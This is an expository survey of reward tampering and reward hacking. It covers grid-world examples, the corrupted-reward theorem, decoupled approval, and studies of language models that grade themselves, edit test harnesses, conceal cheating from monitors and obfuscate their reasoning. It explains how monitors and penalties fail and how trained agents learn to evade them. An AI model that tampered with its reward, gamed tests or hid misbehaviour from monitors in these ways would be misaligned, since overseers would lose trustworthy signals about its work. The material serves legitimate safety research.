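Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

In the first version of the grid, the program that computes the reward has two parameters:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

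Each parameter is a tile in the grid, and its value switches between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. The designer has mistakenly set θ_rock to +1 and θ_diamond to −1 at the start. A user on another tile corrects both values if the agent passes. With one rock and one diamond, an agent that accepts the correction and delivers the diamond earns 1 point per step. An agent that gets both parameters to +1 and delivers both objects earns 2, so an agent that maximizes the reward it receives will do that.

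Everitt and colleagues define tampering as breaking the conditions under which the designer expects the implemented reward function to end up matching the intended one. One such condition is that the user's corrections arrive, so an agent that avoids them by walking around the user is also tampering. Whether an act is tampering therefore depends on what the designer intended, since nothing in the MDP itself distinguishes a parameter tile from any other tile.

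In the second version, the agent can't change the reward function, but the function counts the diamonds in the agent's view, which covers only four tiles. Two special tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to this view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

### When tampering serves the agent's objective

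A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a system an agent might have a reason to influence. It has squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has a reason to influence something only if it can do so and the change would raise its observed reward. In the diagram, anything that meets these conditions lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

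The first grid has two such paths:

- action → positions of the objects → reward
- action → parameters → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the first path. In the second grid, the unwanted path runs from the action through the view to the reward, and the diamonds don't move.

If a diagram has no path through the parameters, the agent has no incentive to change them. A path doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the path would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by changing the parameters. A diagram can rule out an incentive only if no relevant arrow is missing. A designer who omits the arrow from the robot's gripper to the monitor's computer, for instance, has assumed that the gripper can't reach the computer.

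### Judging plans by the current reward function

Changing how the agent evaluates its plans can remove the path through the parameters. At step k, an ordinary agent tries to maximize the sum of R(S_t; θ_t) over future steps t, where S_t is the state and θ_t the reward parameters at step t. Under current-reward-function optimization, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007, the agent instead maximizes the sum of R(S_t; θ_k), using the parameters at step k throughout. It predicts the states each plan would lead to, scores them with the current reward function and picks the plan with the highest total. In the grid, the current function gives −1 for a diamond in the goal area. A plan to switch the diamond parameter and then deliver the diamond still scores −1, so the agent gains nothing by switching it.

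The reward function may still change later, and the agent would then pursue something else. How the agent responds to this possibility depends on whether it considers such changes when it plans.

| Design | Behaviour in the first grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Gets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, foresees later changes | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and collects rocks |
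| Current reward function, ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Learns the intended reward from the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second agent protects its reward function from every change, including the correction. This would be useful if the function were right and the danger were an accidental change. The third agent suits a designer who expects to find mistakes. It plans as though it will always follow its current function, so it has no reason to avoid the user. But it doesn't seek correction either, and it collects diamonds here only because the user is standing along its route.

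The guarantee for the third agent requires two assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on the later parameters themselves. For the second agent, we must also assume that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

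The method also requires the agent to apply the reward function to states it has only imagined, but an agent with a separate monitor normally receives only the reward value for its current state. The designer would therefore have to give the agent a copy of the monitor. The method does not protect against false inputs, or against a wrong reward function that nobody corrects.

The fourth agent treats the intended reward as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, its only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. That is mostly welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent also never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. The designer has to specify this relation in advance, and if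 the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

None of these designs helps in the second grid, where the reward function is intact but its input is false. A reward function could avoid the problem by reading the whole history of actions and observations, which shows that the agent visited the tile for fake diamonds. In principle, a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, because the function can give reward only while the agent acts in exactly that way. But to write this function, a designer would already have to know the right actions, and would then have little need to train an agent.

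In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical alternative in which the reward is based on what the agent believes about the world. The agent has a predictive model that condenses its past observations and actions into a belief state, then uses that state to predict its next observation. The reward function reads the belief state instead of the camera image. In the grid, the agent can clear all the fakes from its view by trying to add a fifth. The model can therefore predict well only if its belief state tracks where the real diamonds are, even while fakes cover the view. The belief remains "no diamonds in the goal area", so a reward function that reads it correctly gives no reward.

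The agent might then tamper with the predictive model. One version of the model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would reward opposite behaviour under the two versions. As before, the remedy is for the agent to judge future beliefs by its current model and ignore later changes to it.

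This removes the incentive to falsify the input only if the reward function interprets beliefs correctly. In a neural network, a belief state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, and an agent could look for beliefs that the function mistakenly rewards as success. Observations must also reveal the truth at least sometimes. If the agent could never clear its view, real diamonds would make no difference to anything it observed later, so its model could predict those observations without tracking the diamonds. Everitt and colleagues support these designs with causal analysis and leave it to experiments to determine whether designers can train agents to have readable beliefs.

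### The corrupted-reward theorem

An agent of the ordinary kind might instead try to work out which of its rewards are false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that no agent can do this in general. They give each state s a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s. In state s, the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

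In an ordinary state, the corruption function C_s leaves the reward unchanged. One example of a corrupt state is a shower that short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, so the robot observes the maximum reward of 1 whenever it stands there, whatever the true reward is.

They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is the true reward it loses over t steps compared with the best policy for that environment. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any environment of a class M. If M allows every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, then for every policy π and starting state s₀,

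Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max over π′ of Reg(M, π′, s₀, t).

In other words, even the cleverest policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy there is.

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes. In world A, the true reward per step is 0 for showering and 1 for baking, and in world B these values are swapped. Corruption can make the observed rewards identical in the two worlds, so the robot behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share f of its time in the shower, it loses f per step in world A and 1 − f in world B. The larger of these losses is at least ½, while the worst policy loses 1. The general proof pairs every environment with one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r.

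The theorem is unsurprising if corruption can take any form, because the observed reward is then unrelated to the true one. A second result is more discouraging because Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a few states are corrupt, that most states have fairly high true rewards, and that the agent can move about freely. Even an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and tries to maximize true reward loses, in the worst case, 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it loses 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent can end up in a corrupt state with a high observed reward because it has no evidence from other states that this one is bad.

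### Feedback about other states

The robot observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor fails. In decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent also receives feedback about states it isn't in. For instance, a person could evaluate a situation from a description, or the agent could infer a state's value from stories or an expert's choices.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each worth 0 or 1, where at most one state corrupts what the agent observes there. Suppose the agent can ask about both states from either one, and both times the answer is "0 for the first, 1 for the second". This answer must be right, because it could only be wrong if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent, which observes only the reward of the state it is in, would see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or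 both 1.

If at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can ask about from more than 2q states, because most of the answers will be correct. It can also learn the true reward by asking from a single state that the designer knows to be safe. The house robot, for example, could ask about the shower from the laboratory where its designers have checked the sensor. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite time this way, but their upper bound on the expected time is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for 100 states, four actions and at most ten steps on average between any two states. The argument also requires the error to depend on where the agent is when it asks, so a majority vote won't help if a supervisor wrongly approves of showers and gives the same answer everywhere.

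Another way around the theorem is to assume that true rewards differ little between nearby states, while false ones differ sharply from those around them, as Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) do in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. In their small grids, the true reward rises from 6 to 10 towards the goal, but a few cells worth 6 display 11. An ordinary agent went to one of these cells and averaged 48 points of true reward. An agent that detected the false rewards and replaced them with a cautious estimate averaged 64, as much as an agent trained on the true rewards, although it needed about twice as many episodes. The designer has to supply a suitable measure of distance between states, and the method would miss corruption that varied smoothly across a whole region.

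### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned decoupled feedback into two practical learning algorithms. The agent learns from approval, which is a supervisor's score for an action in the current state. The score already takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest score and never adds up future rewards. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

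1. It draws an action from the agent's policy, and the agent carries it out.
2. It draws a second action, the query, independently from the same policy.
3. It obtains the supervisor's score for the query, which the first action may have corrupted on the way.
4. It makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the score.

Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next score. An agent that receives scores for its own actions gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose a decoupled agent, which asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, presses with probability p. Queries about working score 1 + 10p on average, and queries about pressing score 10p. Working stays 1 point ahead whatever p is, so the agent learns to work. Uesato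 and colleagues prove that if corruption adds the same amount to the score for every query, one of their algorithms makes the same average update as it would without corruption, even if the supervisor doesn't recognize the tampering.

The proof fails if an action raises only the score for queries about itself. For example, if the button adds 10 to the score for pressing and nothing to the score for working, pressing earns 10p on average and working earns 1. The agent still learns to work if p is below 0.1, but learns to press if p is above 0.1. Consistent with this example, Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate such actions as long as the agent rarely chooses them, but they leave a proof to future work.

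### Rewards that an agent can pick up

In most simulators, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a platform without such a channel. The platform stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent reads as a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later readings.

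Uesato and colleagues tested their algorithms on this platform. An agent collects small apples worth 1 point and can open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
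| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval without decoupling, which had already lowered the rate to 18% with policy gradients. Approval agents don't plan ahead, so they made no detours to reach the blocks and moved them only when collecting apples brought the agents close. The approval scores were also unusually good, because they came from a neural network that had learned the task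 from true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge each queried action without seeing what it leads to.

The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour. It penalized the agent in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability passed 50%. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent that trained against the detector eventually found a subtler way to move the blocks, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without pushing the probability past 50%. A monitor's recall on past agents may therefore be a poor guide to its recall on an agent that loses reward whenever it is caught.

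The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers arranged the environment. Kumar and colleagues report that agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering when the blocks were too far from the apples, so the researchers adjusted the distance. The percentages are useful for comparing the agents, but 78% is not an estimate of how often agents would tamper in other environments.

### Language models that grade themselves

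In the 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues mentioned in the first section, language models had to find their reward function before they could rewrite it. In a late 2025 study, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave models direct control of the reward. "Wireheading" is an older name for taking over one's own reward signal. It comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves and neglected food.

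Two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but its reward was the answer's measured accuracy. In a control condition, the model received the accuracy as its reward and gave no grades.

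On summaries, self-grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when they were the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect. One model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, self-grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. The other model also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

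Both figures for summaries probably exaggerate the models' overconfidence. The accuracy measure, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score poorly. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is a better estimate of the reward's effect. Part of it probably reflects worse summaries rather than higher grades, because when the grade was the reward, the model got no reward for summarizing well. The experiment shows that models learn to use control over their reward when they have it, but it doesn't test whether they would seek that control.

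### Agents that edit their own test harness

Self-improving agents often have partial control over their evaluation. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model, gives it tools, tests it and records the results. In each round the agent edits the harness, and the system keeps the versions that score well. The score serves as a reward even though the model doesn't change.

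Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for tampering in published records of five systems. In one example, a large and mostly harmless change also replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect score. To choose an auditor, they planted tampering edits in real changes, along with harmless edits of similar purpose in the same places, and tested several language models on them. They chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A stronger model found 86.7%, but it raised more false alarms and cost about 30 times as much.

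| System | Rounds with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits behind the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Records insufficient |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

Some of these alarms must be false. If every edit had an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag about 18% of clean rounds with three edits each, which is AFlow's rate, and about 48% of clean rounds with ten. The actual false alarm rate is probably lower, because the harmless test edits were designed to resemble tampering. The auditor also misses about a quarter of planted cases of tampering.

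Wang and colleagues also define tampering broadly. They count any edit that breaks an obligation, such as keeping accurate records or including every test case, regardless of its purpose or whether it raises the score. About half of the findings in AFlow involved results attributed to the wrong source or version, which could easily be programming mistakes. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings involved the part of the harness that evaluates the agent, where an error is more likely to affect which version survives.

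The most worrying result is that edits to the harness can persist. In HyperAgents and DGM, edits flagged in the first ten rounds were still part of the best agent's ancestry after 80 to 100 rounds. A penalty can discourage an agent from making such an edit again, but the existing edit stays in place until somebody removes it.

### A free reset

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) added a single tampering action to a small grid where an agent must find a key and open a door. The agent received a reward for solving the task and bonuses based on four simulated needs: to see new views, pick things up, put them down, and open or close doors and boxes. Each need is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent earns a bonus when an event reduces it. An automatic search had selected the bonus weights because agents learned well with them.

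The extra action set all four needs to zero without penalty, which gave the agent the whole remaining bonus at once. Metoyer classes this as input tampering because the action changes the need levels that the reward function uses. All 20 training runs solved the task without the extra action, but only 4 of 20 did with it, and the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents that received no bonuses averaged 0.286 in a separate set of runs, so a bonus open to tampering seems to have been worse than none. Metoyer had publicly registered a prediction that performance would collapse before the runs began.

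The agents gained very little from tampering. They collected 0.637 points in bonuses per episode with the reset and 0.592 without it, and the maximum possible was about 0.64. They would have earned the most by using the reset and then solving the task as well. Late in training, they used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so they behaved like agents that had failed to learn the task rather than agents fixated on the reset. The most likely explanation is that the reset gave out the bonuses before they could guide the agents towards the key and the door, as they normally do.

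### Isolating the monitor

One defence is to put the reward process out of the agent's reach. Metoyer's experiment directly supports this, because the same agents learned the same task from the same reward when the reset was missing. Kumar and colleagues consider many current systems secure for this reason. Simulators compute rewards outside the simulated world, and engineers often keep a robot away from the machines that calculate its reward. Training on data collected in advance gives an agent even less opportunity to tamper, but in practice designers are likely to alternate between collecting data and training.

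Everitt and colleagues argue that isolation and encryption won't keep up indefinitely as agents become more capable. Part of this argument is well supported. Isolation leaves the incentive to tamper in place, so if an agent finds a gap, training rewards it for using it, as happened with the tampering detector. The claim that capable agents will find gaps in a well-isolated system is a forecast, which the experiments above don't test because in all of them the researchers or the system's designers had put the reward process within the agent's reach.

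An agent that learns purely by trial and error has to find a gap in the reward process by chance before training can reinforce its use, so a designer may only need to make that very unlikely. An agent that can predict the results of actions it has never tried doesn't need to find the gap by chance. The size of an agent's actions also matters. Kumar and colleagues note that a single high-level instruction can set off a long series of small actions, so a complicated form of tampering may take only one choice.

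Some parts of a reward process are much harder to isolate than others. The household robot's owner can move the monitor's program to a locked computer, but the camera has to face the room where the robot works. Giving the monitor its own camera doesn't fully solve this, because the robot can cover that camera and still see where it is going. If the robot shared a camera with the monitor, it would lose information by falsifying the view. Isolation is hardest when people provide the feedback, because an agent can't be isolated from the user it is supposed to help. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a personal assistant steers its user towards addictive games, which makes the user's preferences easier to satisfy and raises the assistant's ratings.

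For a robot or a program with a narrow task, isolation is more dependable today, because the alternatives rest on strong assumptions and experiments in simple simulated worlds. Where the agent has to interact with the source of its feedback, isolation can't be complete, and the design of the learning algorithm matters more. The two approaches can be used together. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with an algorithm like theirs, so that the agent gains nothing from tampering that the detector misses. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. If the detector wasn't used in training, the agent was never rewarded for learning to evade it.

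## How agents learn to satisfy the monitor instead of the rule

An agent can break the rule and still earn a good score without tampering with its monitor. Suppose the household robot's monitor recognises the bedroom only when the light is on. The robot's learning algorithm reduces visits that lose points, but visits in the dark lose none and still save time, so the robot keeps making them. After some weeks it enters the bedroom less often, and nearly always in the dark. The robot doesn't need to know that the monitor exists, because the penalty discourages only the visits the monitor detects.

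### What a penalty selects for

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, describes this selection effect with a small mathematical model. An agent receives a series of tasks, some of which nobody can solve honestly. It can work honestly, cheat openly, or cheat in a way that the monitor detects less often, which Hochberg calls concealed cheating whatever the reason for the lower detection. Success earns 1 point, and a cheat that the monitor detects forfeits the point. The average earnings are

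open cheating: 1 − d_O − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − k − c

where d_O and d_K are the chances that the monitor detects each kind, k is the effort of cheating and c is the extra effort of concealment. Concealed cheating earns more whenever d_O − d_K is greater than c.

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. Suppose also that cheating takes 0.05 units of effort, concealing it takes another 0.1, and honest work on a solvable task takes 0.2.

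| Action | Earnings without a penalty | Earnings with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Without the penalty, the agent learns to cheat openly on every task, and the monitor flags 90% of its answers. With the penalty, an agent that can tell which tasks are solvable works honestly on those and conceals its cheating on the rest. If a fifth of the tasks are unsolvable, cheating falls from 100% of answers to 20%, while flagged answers fall from 90% to 6%. The penalty reduces cheating fivefold, but a developer who sees only the flags would conclude that it had reduced cheating fifteenfold.

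The monitor in this example would have to detect more than 85% of concealed cheating to end cheating on the unsolvable tasks too. An agent that can't tell which tasks are solvable also conceals cheating on some solvable ones. In this example, it does so on any task that it considers more than 31% likely to be unsolvable. Hochberg's model therefore predicts the most concealment on tasks that the agent doubts it can solve.

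The penalty may also seem to work at first, because concealed cheating usually starts out rare. The time it takes to overtake open cheating grows only with the logarithm of the starting ratio of open to concealed cheating, so it takes twice as long when the ratio is a million to one as when it is a thousand to one.

A penalty on top of the lost point widens the gap in expected reward between open and concealed cheating. It deters concealed cheating only if the monitor flags such cheating more often than it flags honest work. Hochberg finds two better remedies. The first is to remove the reward for all cheating, detected or not, for example by repairing the flaw that the agent exploits. Concealed cheating then loses 0.15 points in the example. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about, and they often learn of these from the same monitor. The second remedy is to reward the agent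 for reporting that a task can't be solved, and to check some of the reports. In the example, any reward above 0.55 means that a truthful report earns more than concealed cheating.

### Reading a model's reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to this effect. OpenAI researchers monitored an agent, one of the company's most advanced models of the time, while it learned to write code that passes tests. The agent wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and during training it discovered two hacks that let it skip the tests in almost any task. GPT-4o, an older model, served as the monitor. It caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning, because the agent often stated outright that it meant to get around the tests.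 The researchers could calculate these figures only because a simple text search finds both hacks afterward, so the monitor's recall on subtler hacks is unknown.

The researchers then made the monitor part of the reward for a less advanced agent. This agent could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. It earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor, which this time read only the agent's reasoning, raised no alarm. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than an agent rewarded for passing tests alone. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero. The same monitor caught nearly every cheat when it read the reasoning of the agent rewarded for passing tests alone.

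The timing also fits Hochberg's model. Early in training, the penalized agent wrote more genuine solutions than the other agent and cheated no more than that agent did when the monitor screened its answers after training. About a quarter of the way through, the penalized agent's cheating began to rise quickly. A developer could in principle stop training just before that point, but would need a way to measure cheating without the monitor. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be safer to leave reasoning out of the reward and accept somewhat weaker performance.

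The design probably made evasion easier, since a monitor that also read the agent's edits would have had a good chance of detecting changed tests. But the reasoning may not stay informative even if the monitor is kept out of the reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor that read the reasoning of three models trained on flawed rewards flagged only 18% of the hacks on average.

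### Simple penalties from probes and judges

Wong and colleagues tested what makes monitors fail during training. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model that answered without written reasoning, on three tasks where it discovers a hack without prompting.

| Task | What earns reward | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the tests |
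| Medical advice | 1 point for agreeing with a physician, 0.5 for agreeing only with the patient's wrong suggestion | Sycophancy: telling patients what they already believe |
| Short biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of facts that are true, quality of writing | Inventing facts |

They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training problems. In the programming task, they counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or the share of correct answers collapsed.

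One monitor was a probe trained on unrelated examples to recognise deception, and the other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B. On programming answers collected beforehand, the probe caught 51% of hacks with a false positive rate of 9.6%, and the judge caught 67% with a false positive rate of 3.5%. Every flagged answer lost 3 points.

Most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole. In the first three runs against the judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges on the same answers dropped by 30% to 34%, although the models had never trained against them.

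Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors whose mistakes follow no pattern. They flipped a random 10% or 30% of the true labels, which made the monitors 90% or 70% accurate. These monitors matched or beat the probe and the judge, both at suppressing hacking and at improving the model's programming. The 70% monitor did so even though it was less accurate than the probe (76%) and the judge (86%) had been before training. A model can learn to exploit a judge that tends to misread certain answers, but not a monitor whose mistakes are random.

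More capable judges also stayed more effective during training. The model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against Qwen3 235B, even though the two judges had almost the same recall and false positive rate before training.

### What a hack is worth

Wong and colleagues explain the success of the 90% monitor by comparing expected rewards. Under this monitor, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an attempt at the problem earns about 1.25.

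A hack always passes the tests and compiles, which earns 3.5 points, and loses 3 points in the 90% of cases where the monitor flags it:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, the model's solve rate around the point where hacking usually breaks out. It earns 0.5 for compiling, and the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of attempts:

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

More generally, let C be the reward for passing the tests, P the penalty, p the chance of solving the problem, r the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. The half point for compiling appears on both sides and cancels. An attempt is worth more than a hack when

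r − f > (1 − p) × C / P.

With a penalty equal to the reward, recall minus the false positive rate must exceed the model's failure rate. For the 90% monitor, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is above the failure rate of 0.65. At the start of training, the model solves only about 20% of the problems, so its failure rate is also about 0.8 and the two options are worth about the same.

For the 70% monitor, r − f is only 0.4. A hack is worth 3.5 − 0.7 × 3 = 1.4 points and an attempt is worth 1.05 + 0.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.65, so hacking earns more points unless the model can solve more than 60% of the problems. This is consistent with the training result, because the 70% monitor only had to match a probe and a judge that mostly failed.

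This calculation does not explain why the random 70% monitor did at least as well as the judge. Before training, the judge's r − f was about 0.64, which makes a hack worth 1.48 points and an attempt 1.45, so the judge should have deterred hacking much more strongly. The likely reason it didn't is that the judge's recall falls as the model learns, while the random monitor's stays at 70%. Once the judge's recall drops below about 44%, it deters hacking less than the 70% monitor does.

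A model may not learn to hack even when hacking earns more reward than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues trained some models on easier problems, about half of which the models could solve from the start. Without a monitor, a hack was worth 3.5 points and an honest attempt about 2, yet the models learned to hack in only 60% of runs, compared with all runs on the harder problems. Doubling the length of training changed little. When a model often succeeds honestly, training reinforces its honest attempts from the beginning, and the model may never try the hack often enough to switch.

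A model's earlier training also affects whether it learns to cheat. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle in the form of a small program with an editable test. When they trained the models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating, before applying the same reinforcement learning. Two of these models then cheated in over 96% of their answers. These runs had no penalty for cheating, but a penalty would presumably be less effective on a model that had already learned to cheat.

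### Penalties that are too small or too large

In the programming task, halving the penalty to 1.5 points raises the required value of r − f to 1.3, which no monitor can reach because even a perfect one scores only 1. At a 35% solve rate, hacking then earns more reward on average than honest attempts, even if the monitor catches every hack. In their experiments, Wong and colleagues likewise found that light penalties and monitors with low recall did nothing to stop hacking, and that the model didn't need to evade the monitors.

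Doubling the penalty to 6 points lowers the required value to about 0.33, which the 70% monitor meets. But with a large penalty, false alarms can make doing nothing the best policy, as with the delivery robot that learned to stand still. Here, an agent can do the equivalent by submitting a trivial program that compiles, doesn't attempt the problem and never sets off the monitor. This program earns 0.5 points, and an honest attempt beats it only if p × C is greater than f × P. The penalty therefore has both a lower and an upper limit. The table gives these limits for a solve rate of 35%, calculated from the monitors' recall and false positive rates before training.

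| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 | No limit |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 | No limit |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.1 | 30 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Probe with a lower threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 4.0 | 2.6 |

With the simulated monitors, the penalty has no upper limit because they flag trivial programs as often as honest attempts. For the probe with a lower threshold, no penalty satisfies both conditions. In practice, though, models rarely found the trivial option, and only 12 of the study's 670 training runs collapsed into worthless answers. Making monitors more sensitive generally reduced hacking. Collapse was common only under the heaviest penalty, where it happened in 40% of runs. That penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and carried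 double weight, so nearly every answer lost some points.

Stronger pressure can also damage the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured how much lower the probes scored the trained model's activations than the original model's on the same text, a gap they call representation drift. The trained model's scores fell somewhat further below the original's as the monitor's share of the reward increased, but the correlation was weak (−0.24). Hacking also fell as the monitor's share increased, and that correlation was much stronger (−0.65). Their evidence therefore favours a fairly strong penalty, provided somebody checks the monitor afterwards.

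One run shows why that check matters. A very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them falsely, since hacking never broke out. By the end of training it flagged almost none. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%, even though the run looked like a complete success from the model's answers.

### Dropping flagged answers instead

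A developer can also discard flagged answers so that the model learns nothing from them, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Screening gives the model less information about the monitor, and with probes it eliminated representation drift. Some of these runs still ended in hacking because the probe had missed certain hacks from the start. With judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

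The calculation above suggests why screening is a weak deterrent. A penalty lowers the average reward for a hack, but with screening, every hack that gets through still earns 3.5 points, far more than the average attempt. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the model learns from a tenth as many, but each of those still pushes it towards hacking.

Screening out hacks can fail even when every hack is correctly identified. Wong and colleagues discarded every hack according to the true labels, and 4 of 10 runs hacked anyway. Their definition of a hack excluded answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so these answers stayed in the training data, earned full reward, and taught the model to replace the tests. Penalizing the hacks instead of discarding them would have counteracted this, because the model would have lost points for replacing the tests whenever its solution was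 wrong. A monitor used for screening should therefore also catch answers that use the same method as a hack but solve the problem.

### Better monitors for advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and switched to a stronger judge. They also used the probes to screen answers instead of penalizing them.

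In the medical task, the simple probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The improved probe cut it by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, and the improved judge cut it by 23.2 points. Both brought it down to the level of a model whose reward gave no credit for agreeing with the patient. The improved probe lowered the quality of the medical advice by 1.2 points, and the improved judge didn't affect it. The improved probe reduced sycophancy despite a false positive rate of 48% on answers collected beforehand, which would make it useless for alerting a human reviewer.

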